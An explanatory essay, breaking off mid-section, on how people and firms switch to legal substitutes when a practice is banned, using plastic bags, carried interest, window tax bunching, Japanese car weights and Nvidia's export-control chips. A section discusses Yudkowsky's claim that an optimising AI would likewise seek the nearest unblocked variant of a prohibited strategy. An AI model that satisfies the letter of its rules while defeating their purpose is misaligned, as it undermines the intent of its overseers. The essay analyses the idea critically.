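# Loophole-seeking in human economic behaviour: legal substitutes for banned practices and the design of rules

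## What a legal substitute is

When a government bans, taxes or penalises a profitable practice, the people and firms that depended on it often switch to a close variant that the wording of the rule does not cover. This happens in taxation, lending, drugs, trade and banking. A rule that people can escape in this way may leave the original harm in place or make it worse. Some artificial intelligence researchers also see this behaviour as a sign of how a machine built to maximise something would respond to a list of prohibitions.

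Shopping bags are a simple example. In August 2015 Chicago banned large stores from handing out plastic bags less than 2.25 mils thick (a mil is a thousandth of an inch), and a year later it extended the ban to all chains and franchises. Several of the larger retailers began giving away plastic bags just over the limit. For *Skipping the Bag* (2021), Homonoff, Kao and colleagues posted observers at the exits of twelve grocery stores, eight in the city and four in suburbs with no bag rule, and recorded the bags that 24,002 shoppers carried out. In the last months of the ban, no Chicago shopper in the sample had a thin plastic bag, but 82 percent left with a disposable bag of some kind, compared with 90 percent in the suburbs. Forty-one percent of the Chicago shoppers had a thick plastic bag, which contained about five times as much plastic as a thin one.

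The city repealed the ban at the start of 2017 and replaced it a month later with a small tax on all disposable bags. In the month between the two policies, the share of shoppers using disposable bags did not change. The observers started more than a year after the ban took effect, so nobody measured what shoppers carried beforehand. But Homonoff and colleagues calculate that, even on the most generous assumptions, the ban cut the share of shoppers using disposable bags by at most 18 percentage points.

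### The terms

The letter of a rule is what its words literally cover, which in Chicago was plastic bags under 2.25 mils thick. The purpose of a rule is the outcome the rule-maker wanted to bring about or prevent, here the waste and litter from bags thrown away after one use. The thickness figure was a stand-in for "single-use". San Francisco took it from a definition in California law for the first big American bag ban, in 2007, and many other places copied it. Thickness is easy to measure at a checkout, but it is hard to tell there whether a shopper will use the bag again.

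A loophole is a gap between a rule's wording and its purpose that lets someone obey the wording and defeat the purpose. A legal substitute is a permitted practice that yields most of the gain of a banned one. The thick bag was a legal substitute because the store could keep giving customers a free bag, and it used a loophole because the city had wanted fewer throwaway bags. The two usually occur together, but a legal substitute is identified by what the person gains and a loophole by what the rule-maker wanted.

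A practice can look like a trick without being a loophole. Financial firms sometimes design an instrument that counts as debt under tax rules and as equity under capital rules. Cauble (2017), in *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies*, argues that this inconsistency is not in itself a problem, since each set of rules may classify the instrument in the way that best serves its own purpose. A problem arises when one of the classifications does not suit the purpose of its rules.

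Avoidance means escaping a rule's burden by arranging one's affairs so that the rule as written does not apply, while evasion means breaking the rule and hiding the breach. The United Nations (2014) cautioned that writers have not always used the two words precisely. The campaign group Tax Justice Network objects to the distinction itself in *Tax avoidance and tax evasion*, arguing that much of what is called avoidance is legally uncertain, and that whether it is legal becomes clear only after a challenge in court.

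The objection is fair, and plastic bags illustrate it too. California's statewide ban, passed in 2014, let stores sell thicker plastic bags that counted as reusable. In January 2026, three bag makers agreed to pay $3.35 million to settle allegations that they had broken this law and others by selling bags in the state that were not recyclable, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $3.35 Million Settlement with Plastic Bag Manufacturers* (2026). The settlement does not establish whether the bags were recyclable. Still, calling a substitute "legal" often means only that no court has yet ruled otherwise.

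The last term, optimiser, is broader. It means any person, firm or program that searches for the option scoring highest on some criterion, and it implies no bad intent. A grocery chain looking for the cheapest way to supply bags to its customers is an optimiser, and so is a chess program.

### Four responses to a ban

A Chicago store could respond to the ban in four ways. It could follow the ban's purpose by selling sturdy reusable bags and no longer giving out free ones. It could quit the activity and supply no bags. The ordinance left stores little room to do this, because those that had offered plastic bags now had to provide reusable, recyclable paper or compostable ones. Shoppers, however, could go without bags, and 9 percent did. A store could also evade the ban by keeping thin bags under the counter. The observers in Chicago saw no sign of this, though Homonoff and colleagues cite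 research on developing countries where bag bans failed for lack of enforcement. Finally, a store could adopt the legal substitute and order bags slightly thicker than 2.25 mils.

Thin bags disappear from view whatever the store does, unless an inspector finds the box under the counter. A city that counted only thin bags would therefore have recorded a complete success. Distinguishing obedience from substitution requires measuring what the rule was meant to reduce, in this case all the plastic and paper leaving the store.

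Paper bags are harder to classify. During the ban, 41 percent of Chicago shoppers took paper, as many as took thick plastic, while in the suburbs fewer than one in ten did. The city had expressly permitted paper. A store that switched to paper served the council's purpose if that was to reduce plastic, but was using a legal substitute if the purpose was to reduce throwaway bags of any sort. Classifying responses to a rule therefore requires first settling what the rule was for, and most disputes about loopholes are about that question.

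### Two hard cases

People use the word "loophole" to mean different things. Bittker (1973), in *Income Tax "Loopholes" and Political Rhetoric*, observed that reporters and politicians use it only as a pejorative, and that one man's loophole may be another man's relief provision. According to Manoj Viswanathan's summary, *Heather Field on "Tax Loopholes"*, the legal scholar Heather Field later found speakers applying it to ambiguities in statutes, breaches of the spirit of the law, favours to special interests and ordinary deductions. Field would drop the label, according to a review in Jotwell, because it mostly expresses the speaker's dislike. A definition based on a rule's letter and purpose is worth keeping only if it can sort the cases people argue about.

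A tax deduction that people use as the legislature intended is not a loophole, even if one dislikes it. An American who gives money to charity may deduct the gift from taxable income, and some people give more because of it. The donor has arranged her affairs to pay less tax, but Congress wanted the gift, so the letter of the law matches its purpose. American budget law uses the term "tax expenditures" for the revenue that the government forgoes through special exemptions and deductions of this kind.

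The same charitable deduction can also be used in a way nobody intended. Popular college sports teams used to ask for "mandatory donations" from anyone who wanted season tickets. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that objects to loose use of the word "loophole", accepts this as a genuine one because a mandatory donation in exchange for something is a sale. The provision is the same in both cases, so "loophole" should describe a particular use of a rule rather than the charitable deduction as a whole.

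A gap that legislators leave open after lobbying is a harder case. Managers of private equity, venture capital and hedge funds take part of their pay as a share of the fund's profits, known as carried interest. Because the manager holds that share as a partner, it is taxed at the low rate for long-term capital gains. Schler (2025), in *The State of the Federal Income Tax System*, notes that cash pay calculated in the same way would count as ordinary income. Fortune (2024) reported that the financial industry had killed all of the many bills to end this treatment, and that in 2017 Congress only lengthened the holding period for the low rate from one year to three. Presidents Biden and Trump both supported ending it, but the House still left the provision alone in its tax bill of May 2025. *Trump Wanted to Close This Wall Street Tax Loophole*, published by NOTUS, reports that Republican members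 admitted they had debated closing it and then sided with the private equity industry.

Carried interest is a legal substitute for a fee on any view, since it gives the manager the same money at a lower rate of tax. It is harder to call it a loophole, because Congress wrote a specific rule for it in 2017 and chose how far that rule should go, which makes it difficult to argue that managers who use it are defeating the purpose of Congress. A mere failure to repeal the low rate would be weaker evidence of that purpose. Schler lists tax techniques that almost everyone agrees Congress never intended but that have survived for decades, because the people who benefit come to treat them as normal and any repeal looks like a tax increase. Since Congress has acted on carried interest, the low rate now looks more like a policy, perhaps a bad one, than an oversight.

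That policy also contains a clearer example. The 2017 rule exempts partnership shares held by a corporation. Read literally, the exemption covers S corporations (companies whose profits count as their owners' personal income). A manager could therefore avoid the three-year requirement just by setting one up. Schler thinks this was clearly not intended. The Treasury issued a regulation to exclude S corporations, but its validity has been in doubt since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that courts must find the best reading of a statute themselves instead of deferring to an agency's.

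A legislature can have two purposes at once. California's 2014 ban on disposable plastic bags was meant to reduce pollution and protect jobs, and the thick bags it still allowed defeated the first purpose but served the second. Governor Jerry Brown signed the ban as a measure against "a torrent of plastic polluting our beaches", according to Legal Planet's *California Becomes First State to Ban Disposable Plastic Bags* (2014). One of the bill's Senate backers, quoted in Recycling Today, described it as a compromise that would also protect jobs, and Millet reported that it set aside $2 million to help manufacturers retrain workers and re-engineer their plants to make multiple-use plastic bags. Ten years later, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office (2024) called the allowance for thick bags a loophole and presented a new law against them as honouring the original intent.

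Ignoring these distinctions and calling every legal substitute a loophole makes loophole-seeking look more common than it is. A manager who takes carried interest is using a permission that legislators knowingly granted, as was a Californian grocer who sold thick bags for ten cents.

### The claim and its qualification

The claim that people respond to prohibitions in this way comes, in the form that matters here, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Yudkowsky writes about the risks of advanced AI, and Arbital was a website for explaining technical ideas. The title is his name for the option most like a penalised one that does not trigger the penalty. Most of the page concerns machines, and human behaviour enters as supporting evidence. After a high-yield strategy is "outlawed or penalized", he writes, what takes its place is very often a close neighbour that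 "barely evades the letter of the law". (By the definitions above he means avoidance, not evasion.)

He limits the claim to cases where the actors "expect not to encounter legal or social penalties" for following the letter of the law and ignoring its spirit. This limit matters because the expectation of legal penalties depends on the legal system. In *Summa Holdings*, a 2017 case that Schler discusses, a taxpayer got round the cap on contributions to a tax-favoured retirement account by pairing the account with a special type of export company. The Tax Court sided with the government, which wanted to tax the arrangement according to its substance. The appeals court reversed, and told Congress to fix the problem if it saw one. An adviser who reads that opinion has good reason to expect no legal penalty for the next clever pairing. An adviser in a country with a general anti-avoidance rule,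 a law that cancels the benefit of arrangements made mainly to defeat the purpose of other tax rules, has less reason to expect this, so the claim does not cover that adviser's clients.

The qualification also makes the claim harder to refute, because when a firm passes up an obvious legal substitute, a defender of the claim can always suppose that the firm feared a scandal or a lawsuit. Testing the claim therefore requires evidence of what penalties people expected, gathered without looking at what they later did.

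A collection of striking examples cannot show how common the pattern is. Homonoff and colleagues mention several, including the "binary trigger", a gun part that allows rapid fire, as a bump stock does, but falls outside the federal ban on bump stocks. People remember such stories because the rule failed. "Very often" is a claim about a proportion, so testing it also requires counting the cases in which a substitute was available but nobody used it. Stores in Richmond, California, responded differently to a ban on plastic bags combined with a fee on paper ones. One retailer offered only paper, while a discount store also offered thicker plastic.

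Several causes could have produced the same count of bags at the door. Chicago's chains may have searched for the cheapest bag the ordinance allowed, which is the explanation Yudkowsky's argument depends on. They may equally have copied one another, or bought bags that suppliers had already designed for cities with the same 2.25-mil limit.

The lessons for people who write rules depend on how often people use loopholes, why they use them, and how much is at stake, since a loophole that few taxpayers use can still cost a treasury a great deal if those few are rich. For predicting what machines will do, the cause matters more than the frequency. If people get around prohibitions because they search for the best-scoring option that remains, a program that searches in the same way might be expected to do likewise. If they do it out of habit or imitation, or because a lawyer sold them the idea,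 their behaviour is much weaker evidence about machines. Yudkowsky concedes that people obeying the law "make poor analogies for mathematical algorithms".

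## Why a penalty sends a profit-seeker to the nearest permitted variant

If people get around prohibitions because they search for the best remaining option, we should be able to predict when a penalty will change their behaviour and what they will do instead. Economists would treat this as a choice among several ways of doing business. For each one, the actor takes the profit, subtracts the expected penalty and the cost of redesigning the business to work that way, and then picks the option with the highest result.

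The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a fine of 130 with a one-in-ten chance of detection has an expected penalty of 13. It applies only to acts that fall within the rule's definition of the banned practice, so an act outside that definition has an expected penalty of zero even if it does the same harm. If P is the expected penalty for a banned act, an option with profit V and redesign cost K is worth V − K − P to the actor if the definition covers it and V − K if it does not.

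### A worked example

Suppose a firm earns 100 from a practice that the legislature then bans. The firm knows of three variants that the ban's wording does not cover. After redesign costs, variant A would earn 87, B 76 and C 55. The firm could also earn 60 from honest business, meaning business that respects the purpose of the ban.

With an expected penalty of 10, the old practice still brings in 90, so the firm continues it. Once the expected penalty passes 13, variant A is worth more and the firm switches. It then pays no penalty, so it doesn't matter to the firm whether the figure is 14, 50 or 500. If a legislature sees the same harm continuing and raises the fine, the increase applies to a practice the firm has already abandoned. An outsider who sees the firm switch learns only that the expected penalty is above 13.

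The legislature could instead pass a patch, an amendment that closes one known loophole. If the patch brings A within the ban, the best permitted option is B, at 76. If a second patch closes B, the firm chooses honest business, at 60, over C, at 55, even though C is still legal. The legislature therefore has to find and close only the variants worth more than honest business. If a subsidy or a change in the market raised the value of honest business to 80, the legislature would need to close only A.

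The firm can also go back to breaking the rule. After the first patch, it compares B, worth 76, with the old practice, worth 100 minus the expected penalty, so it moves to B only if the expected penalty is above 24. After the second patch, this threshold rises to 40. The table shows the firm's best choice in each case.

| Acts the ban covers | Expected penalty 10 | Expected penalty 20 | Expected penalty 30 | Expected penalty 50 |
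|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old practice only | Old practice | Variant A | Variant A | Variant A |
| Old practice and A | Old practice | Old practice | Variant B | Variant B |
| Old practice, A and B | Old practice | Old practice | Old practice | Honest business |

When the expected penalty is 20, patching A leads a firm that had been avoiding the rule to break it, so the size of the penalty can matter. Raising it from 20 to 50 has no effect while A is open, but the last patch does not work without that increase. Raising it from 50 to 500 has no further effect in any row.

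All this assumes that someone can list the variants. Yudkowsky's Arbital page gives tic-tac-toe as a case where that is possible. If a rule bars a player from taking the centre square, one can check that none of the other eight squares works almost as well. Yudkowsky expects trouble only in what he calls rich domains, where the rule-writer cannot be sure of having described every relevant variant of the banned act. Most business is a rich domain. Some variants do not exist until a ban gives somebody a reason to invent them, so after a legislature bans A and B, someone may invent a new variant worth 70.

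### Why the substitute is usually close

The firm takes the most profitable option left, whether or not it resembles the banned one. That option tends to be similar because the firm has already paid for equipment, staff and contracts that suit the old practice, and a variant that uses them again costs little to set up. The firm also has customers who want what it was selling. And whatever made the old practice profitable will often survive a small change, as it did in Chicago, where a slightly thicker bag carried groceries just as well.

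Investors do something similar at the end of the tax year. They sell shares that have fallen, in order to claim the loss against tax, and buy similar shares so that the portfolio hardly changes. American law disallows the loss only if the replacement is "substantially identical" to what they sold. Victor Fleischer, a legal scholar, gives this example in *Regulatory Arbitrage* (Texas Law Review, 2010). The investor wants the replacement to be as similar as the law allows, because each further difference moves the portfolio further from the one the investor chose.

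The substitute will be distant when the ban removes what made the old practice profitable, when it covers everything similar, or when an unrelated business was already earning nearly as much. A firm whose old practice earned 100 and whose unrelated sideline could earn 95 would choose the sideline over variant A.

How near a variant is to the original also depends on whether one compares legal status or daily work. Fleischer cites an account of ancient Rome in which heavily taxed small landowners sold themselves into slavery because slaves were exempt. They put themselves under a landlord's protection and went on farming the same land, until the emperor Valens outlawed the arrangement in 368. Their legal status had changed about as much as it could, from free owner to slave, while they did the same daily work as before.

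More recently, Apple put billions in profits into subsidiaries that exploited differences between American and Irish law, as *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) recounts. When Irish officials cracked down, Apple moved the strategy to Jersey, in the Channel Islands, with little change in method. This is one well-known case, and it does not establish that Jersey was the next-best place, but the order of events fits the worked example, in which a profit-seeker whose best option is closed moves to another that does nearly the same job.

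What stays close in these cases is the economics. The legal form or the location can change a great deal, provided the change is cheap enough to be worth making. (For the Roman farmers it can hardly have been cheap, which says something about the taxes.)

### Regulatory arbitrage

Legal scholars call this regulatory arbitrage, which means restructuring a transaction to get better legal treatment while leaving its economics nearly unchanged. In Fleischer's theory, the opportunity comes from a gap between a deal's economic substance and its legal treatment. The law attaches labels to deals, such as "loan" or "sale", and no set of labels can match the economics of every deal precisely. Lawyers can therefore often move a deal from one label to another without changing much about who pays what to whom.

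The theory is most useful on the cost of redesign. Fleischer points out that many sophisticated deals are more cumbersome than they need to be, and argues that lawyers make them so on purpose, accepting higher transaction costs (the costs of finding a partner, negotiating, monitoring and enforcing) in return for lower regulatory costs. Legal scholars had generally assumed that lawyers structure deals to keep transaction costs low. For example, a company may incorporate in Bermuda to save tax even though it would be best governed as a Delaware corporation. A company that needs cash may securitise its assets (turn them into securities that investors can buy) to make its balance sheet look better, even though a secured loan would be simpler. Both choices are rational as long as the regulatory saving is larger than the added cost, as in the worked example, where the firm gives up 13 to escape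 a penalty of 50.

The example also shows how much a lawyer's advice is worth to the firm. With an expected penalty of 50, a firm that knew of no variants would act honestly and earn 60, so it would pay up to 27 to learn about variant A. With an expected penalty of 20, it would keep breaking the rule and earn 80, so it would pay no more than 7. Up to a point, then, a heavier penalty makes loopholes more valuable to find. This fits Fleischer's observation that large companies able to afford elite law firms use the more aggressive structures, though size brings other advantages too. Fleischer also describes legal, professional, ethical and political constraints that limit arbitrage.

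The two deals only need to be close economic substitutes, but the difference in their legal treatment has to be fairly stable, according to Minto, Prinz and Wulff (2021) in *A Risk Characterization of Regulatory Arbitrage in Financial Markets*. Stability matters because redesign costs money, and a firm that expects the legal difference to disappear in three months has only three months to earn that money back.

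Pollman also reports a distinction between jurisdictional arbitrage, in which a company moves its affairs under another country's law, as Apple did, and categorical arbitrage, in which it stays where it is and changes the legal category, as with the securitised assets. One government can deal with categorical arbitrage by amending its rules, but if it does the same against jurisdictional arbitrage, it may only send the business to another country.

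Frank Partnoy's *The Law of Two Prices* (2019) compares regulatory arbitrage with ordinary financial arbitrage. If two identical goods sell for one dollar and two dollars, traders buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one until the prices meet. But if the difference is due to a one-dollar tax on one of the goods, trading will not remove it. Partnoy gives the example of a bank that owns a share worth $100. Rules require the bank to hold extra capital against the share, at a cost of one percent, so the position costs $101. A derivative contract with the same gains and losses carries a capital charge of half a percent, so the position costs $100.50. The two prices remain as long as the rules treat the share and the contract differently, and removing the difference takes a political decision.

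One can object that these are not really the same good, since one of them carries a regulatory cost. Partnoy allows for that reading and replies that the point about trading still holds. This seems right, and it matters for the choice model. An ordinary arbitrage opportunity shrinks as people use it, so late traders gain little. A loophole does not shrink with use, since the hundredth bank to replace its shares with derivatives saves the same half a percent as the first. This is one reason not to expect a loophole to disappear by itself.

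Partnoy also disputes Fleischer's description of regulatory arbitrage as "perfectly legal". Firms differ in how sure they are that an arrangement is lawful. Some go ahead because regulators may not notice and have limited resources to bring cases, only a small fraction of which would reach a judge. For these firms, the expected penalty on the substitute is low but not zero.

Suppose the firm thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a court will treat variant A as the banned practice and impose the penalty. A is then worth 87 minus a tenth of the penalty. With a penalty of 50, A is worth 82, and the firm still chooses it. With a penalty of 500, A is worth 37, and the firm switches to B if B is safe, or to honest business if B is just as doubtful. So the result that a penalty of 500 has no more effect than one of 50 depends on everyone being able to see the boundary between banned and permitted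 practices. When firms are unsure which side of it they are on, a heavier penalty can still deter them, and Yudkowsky's qualified claim does not cover them.

Regulatory arbitrage is a wider category than loophole-seeking, because not every legal substitute is clearly a loophole. Fleischer includes year-end selling of losing shares, which the system "grudgingly" accepts, alongside legal schemes that are clearly loopholes, which undermine the spirit of a law and last only until the government discovers them.

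### Goodhart's law and the multitask problem

This pattern is easy to confuse with the better-known Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target." For example, managers at Wells Fargo, an American bank, had strong incentives to sell more products to existing customers, and the bank measured their performance daily. As the sales goals tightened, some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018), reports that these shell accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million in profit and led to $185 million in penalties. The number of new accounts had been a reasonable sign of new business, but the pressure to meet sales goals made it a much worse one.

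The managers were responding to a reward for reaching a number, not to a ban on an earlier practice. They broke the law to reach it, so they had not found a legal substitute either. The Roman case involved a legal substitute but no measure, since nobody had been using slavery as an indicator of anything. Legal substitution and Goodhart's law overlap whenever a rule uses a stand-in to define what it bans, as Chicago's did with the thickness of bags. Stores could legally switch to thicker bags, which made thickness a worse indicator of what the city wanted to restrict.

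The multitask problem arises when people divide their effort among tasks and their employer can measure only part of the job. In the standard example, a factory pays its workers by the piece and can count the pieces but cannot easily judge their quality. Workers then make more pieces and worse ones. If the factory can check quality, they may overwork the machines instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use this problem to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output. Workers who are rewarded for volume give up pay for every hour they spend on quality. Holmström shows that an employer should not reward volume at all in the extreme case where the worker simply splits time between the two tasks, quality is essential and nobody can measure it. The worker will still do something, provided that some amount of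 work is pleasant in itself.

The piece-rate worker shifts attention to whatever pays, and would do so even if every task were permitted and useful. The worker does not redesign anything or look for gaps in a rule's wording. Loophole-seeking requires a rule that bans a profitable act but permits a similar one.

The two problems also respond differently to a change in the incentive. Holmström treats the Wells Fargo accounts as a special case of the multitask model, in which a worker can raise measured output either by useful effort or by manipulation that is worth nothing to the employer. Paying the full value of each measured unit is then too generous. If each activity costs the worker half the square of the effort put into it, the best rate is half the full value, and each further cut reduces the manipulation a little more. In the loophole example, by contrast, changing the penalty between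 14 and 500 has no effect while variant A is open and clearly legal, and cutting it below 13 brings back the original practice.

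## Numerical thresholds and bunching just inside them

The choice model is hard to check directly because outsiders rarely know what a firm would earn from each variant of a banned practice. Checking is easier when a rule sets a numerical threshold. If people adjust to the threshold, unusually many cases will fall just on its favourable side, as Chicago's thick bags did just above 2.25 mils, and anyone with the records can count them. Economists call the excess "bunching".

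The incentive to bunch is strongest at a notch, a threshold where the total tax or burden jumps. One extra dollar of income at a notch can raise the tax on all the dollars before it. Most income tax brackets begin at what economists call a kink. An American whose income rises one dollar into a higher bracket pays the higher rate on that dollar alone, so the bill hardly changes.

### Measuring the excess

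To measure bunching, economists need to know how many people would be near the threshold if it did not exist. They can't observe this number, so they estimate it from people further away. They sort people into narrow bins by income, or whatever else the rule counts, and fit a smooth curve to the number of people in each bin, leaving out the bins close to the threshold. Extending the curve across the omitted bins gives an expected count for each one.

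The excess is the actual count minus the expected count, summed over the bins just inside the threshold. The gap is the expected count minus the actual count, summed over the bins just outside it. If the curve predicts 100 people just below a threshold and 300 are there, the excess is 200, and about 200 people should be missing from the bins above.

Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, adapted this method to notches to study Pakistan's income tax. They published the final version in 2013 as *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, and a chapter of Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* gives the details. People who move tend to stop right at the line, so the start of the excess is easy to see. The end of the gap is harder to see because they may have come from some way above the line. Kleven and Waseem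 therefore widen the omitted stretch until the gap is as large as the excess.

All this assumes that the counts would have been smooth without the threshold, which may not hold at round numbers. Self-employed Pakistanis tend to report incomes in round thousands, and legislators like to set thresholds at round numbers, so a spike at 500,000 rupees might have been there anyway. Kleven and Waseem therefore compare each threshold with equally round incomes at which the tax does not jump, and separately analyse people who do not report in round thousands. A more convincing check is whether the spike moves when a government moves the threshold, since that is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

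### Nine windows

*The Window Tax* (Oates and Schwab, 2015) traces England's window tax from 1696 to its repeal in 1851 and uses local tax records to see how households responded. Parliament meant it as a tax on property, with windows as a sign of a house's value. Its advantage over an earlier tax on hearths was that officials could count windows from the street, whereas they had to go indoors to count hearths.

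From 1747 the occupant of every house paid a flat two shillings. If the house had ten or more windows, the occupant also paid a rate on every window in it, and the rate rose at 15 windows and again at 20. The table omits the flat charge and gives amounts in pence (twelve to the shilling).

| Windows | Rate per window | Total window tax | Cost of the last window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
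| 10 | 6 | 60 | 60 |
| 14 | 6 | 84 | 6 |
| 15 | 9 | 135 | 51 |
| 19 | 9 | 171 | 9 |
| 20 | 12 | 240 | 69 |

The tenth window cost a household five shillings and the fifteenth cost four shillings and threepence, while the eleventh cost only sixpence. Average income at the time was a little under £20 a year, so the tenth window took more than one percent of it. (Oates and Schwab describe the top rate in one place as starting above 20 windows and in another as starting at 20. The houses in their data fit the second description.)

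Of the 496 houses in the sample for 1747 to 1757, most of them in the market town of Ludlow, 18.8 percent had exactly nine windows. Only 4.2 percent had eight, and the same share had ten. Another 17.7 percent had 14 windows, but only 1.6 percent had 15. At the highest threshold, 6.5 percent had 19 windows and 1.0 percent had 20.

The schedule also explains why the people who bunch are usually those who would otherwise have been just above the threshold. A household that wanted 11 windows could save 66 pence by giving up two, or 33 pence per window. One that wanted 13 had to give up four to save 78 pence, or less than 20 pence per window. A household that wanted 25 would probably have paid the tax.

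In 1761 Parliament began to tax houses with eight or nine windows at a shilling a window, so the eighth window cost eight shillings. In a sample of 170 houses from the next few years, 27.4 percent had exactly seven windows, compared with 3.0 percent in the earlier sample. The later houses were in Wiltshire and Hampshire, so part of the difference could be regional. But when Parliament extended the tax to houses with seven windows in 1766, the number of houses in England and Wales with exactly seven fell by nearly two-thirds, according to the historian M. Dorothy George, whom Oates and Schwab quote.

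A tax record shows how many windows the collector counted, which may differ from how many the house had. Before 1747, many households boarded up windows until the collector had gone and then reopened them. This was evasion, but it produces the same spike in the records as bricking up windows permanently. The 1747 act set a fine of 20 shillings for each window reopened without notice, which is why Oates and Schwab trust the figures from after that date. They also mention a study of French conscripts in which too many men measured just under the army's minimum height and too few just over it, probably because of cheating, since men cannot make themselves shorter.

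A household that permanently bricked up its tenth window had found both a legal substitute and, by the definitions used here, a loophole. The house was worth about as much as before and the tax on it fell to zero, but the household had less daylight. In Oates and Schwab's simulation, which roughly reproduces the Ludlow figures, the tax cuts the average number of windows per house from 16.2 to 14.1. Households' losses beyond the tax they paid equal 13.4 percent of the revenue. The simulation leaves out disease, which doctors at the time blamed on the blocked windows of the poor. In large city tenements, the landlord owed the tax, but the tenants lost fresh air when windows were blocked.

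### People who stayed above the line

No household in the simulation has ten or eleven windows, but some real households did. They may not have made a mistake, since a family can value a window at more than five shillings. It is easier to tell whether people have made a mistake when what they give up is income.

Pakistan's income tax applied a single rate to a person's whole income, and the rate rose in steps. For a self-employed person, earning one rupee above 500,000 added 12,500 rupees to the bill. If the rate rises from 10 to 12.5 percent at that point, someone who reports exactly 500,000 keeps 450,000, while someone who reports 510,000 pays 63,750 in tax and keeps 446,250, which is 3,750 less.

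If the rate rises from t to t + d at income z, this happens over a range above z that is d × z ÷ (1 − t − d) wide. In this example, the width is 0.025 × 500,000 ÷ 0.875, or about 14,300 rupees. Anyone in that range could have more money after tax and more free time by earning less. Economists call an income in this range a dominated choice, because no ordinary preference about work and pay would justify it. If everyone understood the tax schedule and could adjust their income freely, nobody would have an income in this range.

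Using the returns of everyone who filed between 2006 and 2009, Waseem compares the number of people in these ranges with the number that the smooth curve predicts. About 90 percent of the expected wage earners remained. Among the self-employed who did not round their incomes, the share was between 51 and 86 percent at the four upper thresholds that he could analyse. People also bunched at those thresholds, and the excess was 1.7 to 5.5 times the height of the curve. If nobody had stayed put, the excess would have been two to seven times larger.

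Some people in the dominated ranges seem to have misunderstood the tax. Between 15 and 30 percent of them filed returns on which the tax did not match the income, compared with 5 to 10 percent of those just below a threshold. Almost everyone had left the ranges within three years, though others kept entering them. In *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, Anagol, Davids and colleagues explain similar patterns among small businesses in South Africa by assuming that people get only occasional opportunities to change their income. A later section covers other reasons people leave loopholes unused.

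These figures help test Yudkowsky's "very often" because they include people who could have moved and did not, but they measure something narrower than loophole-seeking. Self-employed Pakistanis report their own incomes and face few audits, so some of those just below a threshold had probably hidden income, which is evasion. For wage earners, whose employers also report what they pay, Kleven and Waseem estimate that about two-thirds of the response was a real change in earnings.

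They also found people changing how their income was classified. Pakistan taxed people at the lower rates for wage earners if less than half of their income came from self-employment, and unusually many taxpayers had a self-employment share just under half. This resembles the regulatory arbitrage that lawyers arrange for companies, except that here the legal category depends on a number.

The spikes are large because a notch is a strong incentive, and they don't show that Pakistanis are very sensitive to tax rates. Kleven and Waseem estimate that when the share a self-employed person keeps of each extra rupee rises by one percent, their income rises by only 0.1 to 0.3 percent. In 2008 the government let wage earners choose a schedule that in effect replaced each notch with kinks. The bunching at the old thresholds disappeared, and the kinks produced almost none.

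### Heavier cars in Japan

Companies might hit a threshold more reliably than a shopkeeper filling in a tax form, because they employ engineers to meet specifications. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, tested this on the Japanese car market. Japan sets fuel-economy targets that become easier in steps as cars get heavier, and each carmaker has to meet the average target for the cars it sells. Under the older of the two schedules they studied, a car just under 1,520 kilograms had a target of 13 kilometres per litre, and a car at 1,520 had a target of 10.5.

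A schedule that eases the target as weight rises spreads the cost more evenly among carmakers, since a single target for all cars would be cheap for makers of small cars to meet and very expensive for makers of large ones. But it also lets a carmaker get closer to compliance by adding weight.

Many carmakers added weight to their cars to reach a threshold. The records for 2001 to 2008 contain about 389 cars in the ten-kilogram bin that starts at 1,520 kilograms, compared with about 104 predicted from the smooth curve. Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers had added an average of 115 kilograms to each of the extra cars. Across the market, they find that carmakers had made about 10 percent of vehicles heavier to reach a threshold, by 110 kilograms on average, or roughly a tenth of the car's weight. After the government introduced a new schedule with different thresholds in 2009, the spikes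 moved to the new thresholds.

The averages are probably too low, because Ito and Sallee assume that no car moved up by more than one step. They also count versions of cars rather than sales, so the 10 percent would be different if the heavier versions sold unusually well or badly.

The extra weight was a loophole, since the government wanted to save fuel and heavier cars burn more of it. Heavier cars are also more dangerous to the people they hit. Ito and Sallee put the cost of that extra danger at roughly $1 billion a year, multiplying the added weight by its estimated effect on deaths and by the value economists assign to a life.

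### Chips designed under a limit

Export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) chips involve too few products to plot a smooth curve, but the manufacturers publish the chips' specifications. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, in order to limit China's ability to develop advanced AI, especially for military use.

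The rule covered a chip only if it reached both of two limits, one on how fast it computed and the other, 600 gigabytes a second, on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. The A100, a leading chip from the American company Nvidia, reached both. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It later did the same with its newer H100 and called the result the H800.

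The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia needed to reduce only one figure, and it chose link speed, which mattered less to its customers. Slower links make it harder to train a large model on thousands of chips, but not impossible. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The A800 and H800 were legal substitutes that did much to defeat the purpose of the rule.

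In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on data exchange and adopted a new measure, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Chips that scored 4,800 or more came under the controls, including the A800 and the H800. A weaker chip was also covered if its performance density, the score per square millimetre, was high enough. In the lower band, this meant a score of at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

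Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a performance score of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9, just under both thresholds.

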